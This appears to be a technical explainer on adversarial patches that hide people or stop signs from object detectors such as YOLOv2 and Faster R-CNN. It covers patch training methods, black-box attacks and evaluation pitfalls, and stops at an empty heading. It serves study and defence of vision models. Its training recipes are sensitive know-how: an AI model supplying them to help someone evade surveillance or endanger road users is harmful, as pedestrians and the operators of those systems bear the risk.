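# Adversarial Patches That Make Object Detectors Miss Objects

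## How a detector decides that an object is there

An object detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label (such as "person" or "stop sign") and a confidence score. Self-driving cars use detectors to find road signs, and surveillance systems use them to find intruders. An image classifier has the simpler task of giving one label to a whole image.

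An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of the image, whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model err. It might be a printed square on a shirt or a sticker on a sign. A vanishing attack aims to stop the detector from giving a real object a box of its class, so that a pedestrian can stand in plain view while the detector reports no person. Papers also call this a hiding, disappearance or suppression attack. A mislabelling attack keeps the box but changes the label, so that the detector labels a stop sign as an umbrella, for example. A fabrication attack produces a box where there is no object. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) drew these distinctions in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, and Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use much the same ones in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*.

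A detector uses a few scores to determine whether to output a box, and a vanishing attack works by lowering those scores. The research often uses YOLOv2, a one-stage detector that predicts boxes and classes in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector that first proposes regions and then classifies each one.

### YOLOv2

*YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced the detector YOLOv2. Given a photograph of a street with a pedestrian, a parked car and a stop sign, YOLOv2 runs one convolutional network (a stack of small filters that slide across the image) over the whole photograph. The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a photograph of 608 by 608 pixels becomes a grid of 19 by 19 cells, each representing a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

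The network predicts five candidate boxes at every cell, or 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 for the photograph, and most of them lie on road, wall and sky. The five start from template shapes that Redmon and Farhadi obtained by clustering the hand-drawn boxes in the training data. Tall, thin shapes are common among these templates. Four numbers per box then adjust its position and size. A box can extend over many cells, but its centre must stay within its own cell.

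A fifth number gives the objectness score, the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all. Strictly, the score also measures fit. In training, its target is

Pr(object) × IoU(box, object)

where IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the box shares with the true object's box, divided by the area that the two cover together. A box on empty road should score near 0. So should a box that only clips the pedestrian's elbow.

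Each box also gets 80 class scores, one for each kind of object in the training set. In YOLOv2, these scores are conditional, so the "person" score estimates the probability of a person given that the box contains an object. With the box's other five numbers, this makes 85 numbers per box, or 425 per cell.

The detector then multiplies. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, set out the rule for the first version of YOLO:

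Pr(class | object) × Pr(object) × IoU = Pr(class) × IoU

The detector multiplies a box's class score by its objectness score to get the confidence that the box holds an object of that class. If the best box on a pedestrian has an objectness score of 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9, the confidence that it holds a person is 0.72.

The detector then discards every box whose highest product falls below a fixed threshold. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gives YOLOv2's default threshold as 0.25 but uses 0.1 for its own attacks on stop signs, which makes them harder. The pedestrian's box easily passes the default threshold. An attacker could remove it by pushing objectness below about 0.28 while the "person" score stays at 0.9, or by pushing the "person" score below about 0.31 while objectness stays at 0.8. Smaller drops in both would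 also work. The same object can therefore be missed at one threshold and detected at another, which complicates any count of successful attacks.

Several boxes on the pedestrian will usually pass the threshold, because neighbouring cells can each produce a decent fit. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. The street photograph ends up with one box each for the pedestrian, the car and the sign.

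The surplus of candidates is deliberate. The first YOLO predicted only 98 boxes per image. When Redmon and Farhadi moved to a design with more than a thousand, recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) rose from 81% to 88% in their intermediate model, though overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Faster R-CNN

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) instead detects objects in two stages that share a feature map. A convolutional network produces this map from the same street photograph, now scaled to 1000 by 600 pixels. The map is a grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each holding a list of numbers that describe the picture around that point.

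The first stage is the region proposal network (RPN). It evaluates nine candidate boxes at each position, in three sizes and three proportions, so the photograph yields 60 × 40 × 9, or roughly 20,000, candidates. For each candidate, the RPN computes an adjustment to the box's edges and an objectness score, which is the probability that the box shows an object of any known class rather than background. The RPN does not distinguish between classes, such as pedestrians and cars.

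Many of these boxes are nearly identical. A first round of NMS deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one with an IoU above 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 proposals. The detector ranks these by objectness and passes on the best, up to 300 in Ren and colleagues' main tests.

The second stage is a slightly older detector, *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), which can work with proposals from any source. For each proposal, it cuts out the matching part of the feature map, reduces it to a small grid of fixed size (7 by 7, for example), and computes probabilities, which sum to one, for each object class and for "background". It also refines the box once more, separately for each class. A threshold then removes low-probability results, and a final round of NMS within each class removes duplicates.

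YOLOv2 multiplies objectness into the final confidence, so halving a box's objectness halves the confidence of every class in that box. Faster R-CNN uses objectness only to choose which proposals reach the second stage, where the class probability alone is the confidence. Faster R-CNN can therefore miss a pedestrian at either stage, because no usable proposal reaches the second stage or because the second stage classifies the proposals it receives as background.

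### Why one suppressed box is not enough

An attacker can fool a classifier by changing the one set of class scores it produces for the picture. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker has to suppress many overlapping candidate boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) normally keeps the highest-scoring box and discards the others that overlap it, but if a patch lowers only that box's score, NMS can keep one of the others instead.

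If the pedestrian in the YOLOv2 photograph is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, a second box of the same size, centred one cell lower, is offset by 32 pixels. The two boxes share 268 of the 332 rows they cover together, an IoU of 0.81. On a clean image, NMS deletes the second box as a duplicate. If a patch cuts the best box's score from 0.72 to 0.10 but leaves the second's at 0.55, the best box fails the threshold and NMS no longer deletes the second. The detector still reports a person, in a box about a tenth of the figure's height too low. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, say detectors are hard to fool because an attack must defeat all the candidate boxes that overlap the object at the same time, usually hundreds or thousands. For YOLOv2, which has 1,805 boxes in the whole image, the number must be towards the low end.

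For YOLOv2 the condition for a pedestrian to vanish is

max over i of [ objectness(i) × person score(i) ] < threshold

where i runs over every candidate box that could pass for a detection of that pedestrian. An average will not do. Ninety-nine boxes at zero and one at 0.3 still make a detection at the default threshold.

An attack on Faster R-CNN can change which boxes the RPN proposes. Xie, Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), where their attack altered every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. They first targeted the roughly 300 proposals that the RPN had made on the clean image, but the altered image could produce different proposals, which the second stage might still classify correctly. They therefore raised the RPN's NMS threshold from an IoU of 0.70 to 0.90 while computing the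 attack. This left about 3,000 proposals, packed so densely that most plausible boxes lay within a few pixels of one under attack.

On one version of Faster R-CNN, the attack by Xie and colleagues cut mean average precision (mAP, a summary of detection accuracy across all classes, where higher is better) from 69.1% to 5.9%. Randomly shuffling the perturbation's values left mAP at 68.7%, so the damage came from the pattern and not from noise alone. However, Xie and colleagues wanted to cause wrong labels and could change the whole image, whereas an attacker with a patch has to affect all the boxes on an object from one small area.

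An experiment that Ren and colleagues ran to understand their own design suggests how redundant the proposals are. With a fixed second stage, the 300 proposals with the highest objectness gave an mAP of 56.8%. When they ignored the objectness scores and drew 1,000 proposals at random, mAP was still 55.8%. With only 100 random proposals, it fell to 44.6%. Scrambling the RPN's ranking would therefore achieve little against a detector that passes on a thousand proposals. The attacker has to keep nearly all the good proposals from reaching the second stage, or make the second stage fail on each of them. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018), which targeted Faster R-CNN's detection of a stop sign, took the second approach and attacked the classification of every surviving proposal at once.

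This helps explain an early failure. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues at Google published a patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it "toaster". In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted that patch into a photograph and ran Faster R-CNN on it, but the detector still recognised all the objects. They attributed this to the number of targets, writing that Faster R-CNN generates about 20,000 regions for classification. That figure fits the candidates that the RPN scores, of which only a few hundred reach the classifier. Their argument still holds, because a few hundred targets is far more than the single one in image classification.

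The toaster result shows that a patch made for classifiers may not work on detectors. Brown's patch was made to change the label of a whole picture, but a detector labels each box separately, so a patch that looks very much like a toaster can get its own box and leave the pedestrian's box unchanged. The result is not evidence that detectors resist patches in general. Liu and colleagues later disabled Faster R-CNN with DPatch, a patch they trained on the detector itself.

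Replacement by NMS also happens only in some detectors. Nguyen and colleagues point out that DETR, a transformer-based detector, does not use NMS, so the account above would need changes to apply to such models.

### What the attacker controls

In most of this research, the attacker can only print something and put it in front of a camera. Chen and colleagues rule out changing pixel values after the camera has recorded them. They also limit the attacker to parts of the object where a change would look unremarkable, and forbid altering its shape, because anyone can defeat a stop-sign detector with a sign that no longer looks like a stop sign. Eykholt and colleagues likewise let the attacker change objects in the scene but not the sensors or the software behind them. The pattern therefore has to work despite the effects of the printer, the lens, the weather and a changing angle of view.

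The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, meaning the model's structure and weights, which is a generous assumption. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the detector's output for any image. They can also compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel of the patch to lower a chosen score. The attacker can do all this in advance on a copy of the model, taking as long as necessary, and then bring the printed patch to the scene.

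A black-box attacker has no access to the detector's weights. The attacker can send images to the model and observe the boxes and scores it returns, or train the patch on a surrogate, a different detector whose weights are available, and hope that it transfers to the target. Eykholt and colleagues tested transfer by making stop-sign patterns with white-box access to YOLOv2, filming them, and running the same videos through Faster R-CNN. Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

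White-box access to many detectors is freely available. Redmon and Farhadi put their code and trained weights online, and Chen and colleagues took their Faster R-CNN from a public collection. Anyone who deploys one of these models as downloaded is exposed to white-box attacks. A company that trains its own weights and keeps them private is less exposed, but how much less depends on how well patches made for other models transfer to its own.

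## How a patch is trained

An attacker who has a detector's weights can train a patch much as an engineer trains a neural network, except that the attacker adjusts the patch's pixels to increase the detector's errors rather than adjusting its weights to reduce them. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used this method in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) to hide people from the YOLOv2 detector. The patch is a printed square, about 40 cm on each side, that a person holds in front of the body.

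Earlier attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and colours. People differ in clothing, build and pose, and an intruder can't know exactly how the camera will frame them. Thys and colleagues therefore needed a universal patch, meaning one pattern trained to work on many images.

### The training loop

Thys and colleagues started with a square of random pixel values and the Inria dataset, a collection of photographs that mostly show pedestrians at full length. They avoided larger collections such as COCO, where even a lone hand can carry the label "person", because these offer no consistent place to put a patch. The procedure then runs as follows:

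1. Run YOLOv2 on the unaltered photographs and record the box around each person it finds.
2. Take the current patch and change it at random, for example by rotating it slightly or making it darker.
3. Paste the changed patch at the centre of each recorded box.
4. Run YOLOv2 on a batch of these patched photographs.
5. Compute the loss, a single number that is high if the detector still gives high scores or if the patch would be hard to print and film.
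6. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and change the pixels slightly to reduce it.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat many times while YOLOv2's weights stay frozen. The detector supplies the boxes in step 1, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand, and any video of people can be used for training. An attacker could even use footage of the scene where the patch will appear. Thys and colleagues presumed this would work better than a general dataset, but did not test it.

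Their loss has three parts:

L = L_obj + α × NPS + β × TV

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the "person" score, and they set the weights α and β by trial. NPS and TV are penalties on the patch, explained below. Step 6 used Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm that adapts the step size for each pixel.

Most vanishing attacks fit a more general form of this objective:

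minimise over P: E over I, t of [ L_det( f( A(P, I, t) ) ) ] + α × NPS(P) + β × TV(P)

Here P is the patch, I is an image, t is a random transformation and f is the frozen detector. A is the operation that transforms the patch and pastes it into the image. Brown and colleagues defined this operation for their toaster patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). L_det measures how strongly the detector still responds to the object, and E is the expectation, or average, over all images and transformations. The minimisation is outside the average, so the same P is used for every image, which makes the patch universal.

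No one can compute that average exactly, so each update estimates it from a small random sample, and training takes many updates. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, ran 300,000 iterations for a patch against YOLOv3. Wu and colleagues trained on 10,000 photographs containing people.

### Why every step must be differentiable

Step 6 depends on the chain rule from calculus. If x is the patched photograph and s the detector's scores, then

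∂L/∂P = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂x × ∂x/∂P

The first two factors come from the loss and the detector, and the third comes from rotating, resizing and pasting the patch. If any factor is zero everywhere or does not exist, the attacker gets no information about how to change the patch. Thys and colleagues therefore required a gradient through every operation between the patch and the loss.

Rotation and resizing meet this requirement because each pixel they produce is a weighted sum of patch pixels. Suppose one pixel of the photograph is 0.7 times patch pixel a plus 0.3 times patch pixel b, and the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit of brightness added to that photograph pixel. It then contributes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the gradient for a and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the gradient for b. The full gradient for a is the sum of such contributions from every photograph pixel that a influences, in every pasted copy of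 the patch.

If a step rounds brightness to the nearest of 256 levels, a tiny change in the patch usually does not change the step's output, so the gradient is zero. The confidence threshold and NMS cause a similar problem because they delete boxes. Wu and colleagues compute their loss from the scores of all candidate boxes, before either step. The first run of the detector, in step 1, needs no gradient because it only determines where the patch goes.

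A real printer and camera offer no gradient at all, so the attacker has to simulate their effects with operations that do.

### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) trains a patch to work under changes of angle, distance and lighting. It optimizes the patch's average performance over random variations of these conditions, so a pattern that works at only one angle scores badly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), sampling new transformations at every update.

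Thys and colleagues rotated their patch by up to 20 degrees each way. They also varied its scale, brightness and contrast and added noise, but gave no ranges for these. Two other papers are more specific:

| Random change | Thys and colleagues | Lee and Kolter | Athalye and colleagues, flat images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in the image plane | up to 20° each way | up to 10° each way | up to 22.5° each way |
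| Tilt out of the plane | none | up to 5° each way | none |
| Size | varied | 80 to 120 pixels square | 0.9 to 1.4 times |
| Brightness | varied, with contrast | multiplied by 0.4 to 1.6 | up to 0.05 added or subtracted |
| Noise | added | none | standard deviation up to 0.1 |

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images so that a classifier would give each one a randomly chosen wrong label. The classifier gave the intended label an average of 96.4% of the time across 1,000 new random transformations of each image. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints.

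The evidence for detectors is more limited. *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that YOLO's confidence in a person fell as the number of random transformations used in training rose from 5 to 1,000, but the experiment used only 32 training images and three test images. Wu and colleagues printed two YOLOv2 patches, one trained with random transformations and one trained with only resizing. The first lowered average precision more, a measure that summarises a detector's accuracy over all confidence thresholds. Its advantage was smaller when they counted how often the person went undetected at a fixed threshold.

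Training on more varied transformations can also weaken a patch. When Wu and colleagues added simulated fabric crumpling, the patch became less effective, even on real shirts. They think the extra distortion made the optimisation too difficult. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. They offer no guarantee for conditions outside that range. Because a patch has a fixed area, training it for every angle probably makes it less effective at the most likely angles.

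### Patterns that a printer and camera can reproduce

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured how much printing distorts a pattern. They were attacking face recognition, which they could fool digitally by changing the pixels of a face by an average of 1.7 levels on the 0–255 scale. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, more than enough to obscure such a change. They switched to bold patterns on printed eyeglass frames and added the two penalties that Thys and colleagues later adopted.

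The total-variation penalty (TV) discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which cameras are unlikely to capture accurately:

TV(P) = sum over i, j of √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

where p(i,j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j. Take a grey pixel of value 0.50. If the pixel below it is 0.53 and the one to its right is 0.54, it contributes √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 to the sum. If those neighbours are 0.80 and 0.90, it contributes 0.5, ten times as much.

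Eykholt and colleagues adopted a version of TV after their first stop-sign patterns came out heavily pixelated and worked less well as the camera moved away. From far enough away, for example, a camera records a fine black-and-white checkerboard as flat grey. Wu and colleagues used TV because their patch shrinks when they paste it into a photograph, and some of its pixels then hardly ever affect the result. A small TV penalty pulls these pixels towards the values of their neighbours instead of leaving them at arbitrary values.

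The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. Sharif and colleagues printed a broad palette, photographed it and reduced the colours they got back to a representative set of 30. Thys and colleagues compare each patch pixel with the nearest colour in such a set:

NPS(P) = sum over pixels p of [ min over printable colours c of |p − c| ]

Suppose the printer can produce only black (0, 0, 0), white (1, 1, 1) and a dull red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), where the three numbers are the amounts of red, green and blue. A pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) is 1 away from black, about 1.41 from white and √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.24 from the dull red, so it adds the smallest distance, 0.24, to the score. A dull red pixel adds nothing.

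Sharif and colleagues' original formula multiplies the distances to all the printable colours instead of taking the smallest. Both versions give zero for an exact match, but the product can also be tiny when no colour matches. If all 30 colours are 0.5 away from a pixel, the product is about one billionth, while the minimum is 0.5.

The NPS leaves fewer colours to work with. *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) says it weakened a set of printed patches meant to make a detector report a false stop sign. Some attackers omit it. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) describes patches shown on a screen and trained with the TV penalty but no NPS. Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error as one more random transformation and multiplied each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 during training. This suited their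 3D printer, whose colours varied from one print to the next.

The weights on the penalties are largely guesswork. Sharif and colleagues used 0.15 for TV and 0.25 for NPS, and said that a broad search for better values would have taken too much computation. Both penalties are sums over pixels, so with the same weights they count for more on a patch with more pixels. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) avoids this by dividing each sum by the number of pixels.

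Pixel values also have a hard limit. An image can hold only values from 0 (no light in that colour channel) to 1 (full brightness), but a gradient step can easily go past either end. Lee and Kolter therefore clip the patch after each update:

P ← clip to [0, 1] of ( P + α × sign(gradient) )

Here α is the step size, and because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel moves by the same amount regardless of its gradient's size. Lee and Kolter add the step because they are increasing the detector's overall error, whereas Thys and colleagues are decreasing a score. With a step of 0.1, a pixel at 0.95 would rise to 1.05, and clipping returns it to 1. Without clipping, it could reach 5 over many updates, a value that a program can feed to a detector but that no printed surface can match, since it is five times as bright as white. Lee and Kolter point out that DPatch, the earlier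 patch against Faster R-CNN and YOLO, did not clip pixel values, so its patches were not valid images. The NPS is still needed with clipping, because many printers cannot match some valid pixel values, such as pure red.

### Training without the detector's weights

A black-box attacker cannot calculate the gradient, but can estimate it from the scores the detector returns. Testing one pixel value at a time would be very slow, because a colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values and each would need at least one query per update.

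Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, reduced the problem to 128 numbers. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, and searched for a list whose picture hides people. At each update they add random noise to the list n times, generate n patches, paste them into images and query the detector. They then estimate the gradient as

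g ≈ 1/(nσ) × sum over i of [ L(i) × ε(i) ]

where ε(i) is the noise in trial i, σ its scale and L(i) the resulting loss. With a single number, σ = 0.1 and two trials, suppose noise of +1 gives a loss of 0.6 and noise of −1 gives 0.4. The estimate is (0.6 − 0.4) / (2 × 0.1) = 1, so the attacker lowers the number. With 128 numbers and few trials the estimate is much noisier.

This method needs no differentiable path from patch to loss. The attacker uses only the final output, so rounding, thresholds and NMS can all stay in place. However, the method needs many queries. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 110,000 for Lapid and colleagues' attack.

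*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) hides aircraft in overhead images by placing several small squares of plain colour on each one. It searches only for the squares' positions and colours, using differential evolution, which does not estimate a gradient. This algorithm keeps a population of candidate arrangements and creates new ones by combining existing ones. It generally keeps a new arrangement if the detector's confidence in the aircraft falls. To narrow the search, *ColorFD* first slides coloured squares over each aircraft and records where they affect the confidence most.

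The other black-box approach is to train the patch on a surrogate model, using ordinary gradients. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who build the surrogate by querying the target and imitating its answers. An attacker can also use a public detector as the surrogate and send the target no queries, which matters if the target is a surveillance system whose output only its operator can see.

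In Eykholt and colleagues' transfer test, the YOLOv2 patterns also hid the stop sign from Faster R-CNN in some of the footage, even though the two detectors have different designs. Lapid and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they object that a good surrogate requires knowledge of the target's architecture and training data, and the computing power to train it. Still, Guo and colleagues note that success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by training a patch on two or three detectors at once, adding up their losses.

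## How to tell that an object has really vanished

Training a patch lowers the detector's scores on the training images, but the detector may still report the object. Researchers therefore test the finished patch on new images or video. They use several measures, which can lead to different conclusions about the same patch.

### What each measure counts

Most measures start by matching the detector's boxes to the real objects. A box is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with the object's labelled box reaches a set minimum, usually 0.5. Any other box is a false positive. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects found.

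Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. To compute it for one class, researchers rank every box in the test set by confidence, go down the list, and note precision P and recall R after each box:

AP = sum over i of (R_i − R_(i−1)) × P_i

The mean of the average precision over classes is called mAP. Some papers, such as *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), also average over minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95.

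Average precision (AP) depends on the order of the boxes' confidence scores, not on their values. Suppose a patch cuts the confidence of every person in a test set from 0.9 to 0.1, while all false boxes score below 0.1. AP stays the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.25 no longer reports any of the people, so recall at that threshold drops from 100% to zero.

For vanishing attacks, the attack success rate is often 1 minus recall at a fixed threshold. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that both this rate and mAP overstate the danger to pedestrians. A patch can make the detector replace one good box with several partial ones, or with a single box around the head and chest. If that single box lies inside the pedestrian's full box and covers 40% of it, the IoU is 0.4 and the pedestrian counts as missed, although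 a car would probably still brake.

By their own measure, an attack succeeds on an image if at least one person in it has vanished, meaning that no reported box overlaps that person's box at all. The table gives their results on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets, for random noise and for two patches trained on YOLOv2, one from the earlier attack T-SEA and one from their own attack, P³A.

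| Patch | mAP | Success rate (1 − recall) | Images in which someone vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5 | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| P³A | 27.0 | 52.6% | 47.5% |

T-SEA is far more harmful than noise when judged by mAP, but it made someone vanish completely in only 2.9% more of the images. The two measures can even rank patches in opposite orders. When Cao and colleagues trained both attacks on YOLOv4-tiny and tested them on YOLOv3, T-SEA lowered mAP further (to 35.1, against 40.6 for P³A), but P³A hid someone in more images (56.7% against 47.9%). They designed P³A's loss with their own measure in mind, which favours P³A here.

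The measure counts an attack as a success if at least one person in the image vanishes. If an image shows five people and each has an independent 5% chance of being missed, the chance that at least one vanishes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. This may be why even random noise scores so high. In a crowd, however, a neighbour's box can overlap a person who has vanished, and the measure then counts the attack on that person as a failure.

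Other per-image tests use scores instead of boxes. MohajerAnsari and colleagues, for example, require the confidence of the image's top class to fall by at least 0.25 and end at or below 0.10. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) proposes measuring the average reduction in objectness score. This shows how strongly a patch acts, but a car whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 loses half its objectness and is still detected at a threshold of 0.25.

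For video, researchers usually report the share of frames in which the detector misses the object. A rate of 50% could mean that the detector misses the object in every other frame or for half the video without a break, which is much more dangerous on a road. Cao and colleagues therefore report the largest number of consecutive frames in which the detector misses the object. As a car approached a pedestrian wearing their printed patch, the detector missed the pedestrian for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 12 frames for the patch by Thys and colleagues.

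The share of frames in which the detector misses the object also depends on the camera's path. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed real scenes in 3D and rendered the same patch from many positions. Attacks that worked from the view used to create the patch often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances.

### Occlusion

A patch on an object also covers part of it, and a detector may miss a partly covered object whatever the pattern. Wu and colleagues checked for this with a plain grey patch. They tested it on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes, alongside a patch trained to hide people. Some of the resulting APs were:

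| Class | No patch | Grey patch | Patch trained on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 |
| TV monitor | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 |
| Horse | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 |
| Aeroplane | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

For people, the grey patch alone accounts for 47.5 of the 77.8 points lost, and training accounts for the other 30.3. For aeroplanes, grey accounts for 74.5 of the 75.5 points, so training added almost nothing. The first and last columns alone are therefore misleading, because they make a patch trained on people look very effective on aeroplanes. The evidence of transfer to TV monitors is much stronger, because grey had little effect on them. Wu and colleagues also trained a patch on horses, but it hid them less well than plain grey, leaving horse AP at 27.9.

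The aeroplane result does not rule out that the pattern affects aeroplanes. With the grey patch, AP was already only 3.0, so even a perfect pattern could have lowered it by at most 3 points. A smaller patch would have left more room to measure the effect of training.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this problem by scoring a patch only on images where the model still finds the person under a grey patch of the same size:

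conditional success = (images that survive grey but fail with the trained patch) / (images that survive grey)

Suppose a grey patch hides the person in 40 of 100 images, and a trained patch hides the person in the same 40 and in 30 more. The trained patch's raw success rate is 70%. Subtracting the grey patch's 40% gives 30%, which understates the pattern's strength because the pattern could make a difference only in the other 60 images. The conditional rate counts only those 60, so it is 30/60, or 50%. The images in which the person is still detected despite the grey patch differ from model to model, so two models' conditional rates may be based on different photographs.

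Liang and colleagues also divide the failures into three kinds: no box, a box on the patch, and a box somewhere else. For YOLO11s, a recent version of YOLO, the conditional rate was 78.3%, and it returned no box in 72.8% of the surviving images. Grounding DINO-Base, a detector that finds whatever a text prompt names, had a rate of 40.2% on street scenes, but it returned no box in only 1.4%. Its headline rate is a poor measure of vanishing because in nearly all its failures it drew a box in the wrong place.

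They consider a misplaced box worse than no box, because the rest of the system gets no sign that anything is wrong and may misjudge the person's distance. Cao and colleagues treat a box on part of a pedestrian as harmless. Which view is right depends on what the box is used for. Any box in the car's path may be enough to trigger emergency braking, but planning a route around a pedestrian requires a box with the right position and size.

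The choice of control patch matters too. On COCO photographs of people, YOLOv2's AP was 63.6 without a patch, 52.0 with random noise, 48.0 with grey and 43.4 with a crop from a Seurat painting that resembles Wu and colleagues' trained patch. The trained patch reduced AP to 10.7. If a trained patch were weaker, comparing it only with noise could make the training look more effective than it was.

Wu and colleagues used a white poster and an upside-down copy of their YOLOv2 patch as controls in their printed tests. The upside-down patch covers the same area with the same colours and textures, so it tests whether the exact pattern matters. It performed poorly, which suggests that a busy texture is not enough and that the trained patch exploits something specific in the detector.

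### False positives

A patch can also lower AP without hiding anything, if the detector reports the patch itself as an object. Take ten photographs with one person in each, all detected at a confidence of 0.8 with no false boxes. AP is 100%. Now add a patch that gets its own "person" box at 0.95 in every photograph. The ten false boxes go to the top of the ranking, so precision is 1/11 at the first real person and 10/20 at the last:

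AP = 0.1 × (1/11 + 2/12 + … + 10/20) ≈ 0.33

AP has dropped from 100% to 33%, although the detector still finds all ten people. If the patch's boxes had scored 0.7, they would have ranked below the boxes around real people and AP would have stayed at 100%.

In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) wanted to show that a patch in the corner of an image can make a detector miss objects elsewhere, so they had to rule out occlusion by the patch. For each class, they kept only images in which no object of that class overlapped the patch. They then ran YOLOv2, deleted any false positives that overlapped the patch, and computed AP from the remaining boxes.

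With this correction, mAP was 76.0 without a patch, 76.3 with a white patch and 76.2 with random noise, but it fell to 55.4 with patches trained separately for each image. Neither occlusion of the target nor detections of the patch can explain that drop. However, Saha and colleagues counted every box with a confidence above 0.005, so these mAP values do not show how many objects would vanish at an ordinary threshold such as 0.25.

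A simpler safeguard is to report misses and false alarms separately, since both lower mAP but only misses are evidence that objects vanished. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which attacks detectors for radar images, reports both alongside mAP. With its patch, the detector missed 41.3% of objects and produced about one false alarm per image.

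"Attack success rate" can also refer to false positives. *DisPatch* (2025) tests a defence against patches that make detectors report nonexistent objects, and counts these attacks as successful if the detector draws a sufficiently confident box on the patch. Saha and colleagues delete such boxes before scoring.

### Counting boxes against a white patch

Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, built the occlusion control into their success rate. They wanted to suppress every detection in an image, so they compared the number of boxes under the trained patch with the number under a white patch of the same size in the same place:

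success = average over images of max(0, 1 − N_adv / N_white)

Suppose the detector returns 4, 2 and 5 boxes on three images with the white patch, and 1, 0 and 6 with the trained patch. The first image scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 and the second scores 1. The third would score −0.2, which the formula raises to 0. The average is 1.75/3, or about 0.58.

The formula counts boxes without matching them to objects. The one remaining box in the first image could be a false detection of the patch, in which case all four objects have vanished and the score is too low. The third image scores 0 whether its six boxes mark the original five objects and one false alarm, or are all false alarms with every real object missed.

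Raising negative values to zero also biases the result upwards. If a harmless patch changes the box counts from 4 and 4 to 3 and 5, the total stays at eight, but the success rate is (0.25 + 0)/2, or 12.5%. Applying the same formula to a random-noise patch would show how much of a reported rate comes from such fluctuations. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried other plain colours in place of white and found no significant difference, but plain colours may disturb the detector less than noise does.

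A patch's measured success also depends on chance. Researchers trained a patch ten times with the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the images. Success varied by up to 2.15% within the last five epochs (passes through the training data) of a single run. Even after they averaged over those epochs, it varied by up to 3.75% between runs. If a paper trains each patch only once, a reported gain of two points may therefore be due to chance. The 3.75% applies to one method on YOLOv3, and other methods could vary more or less.

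### Controls in recent papers

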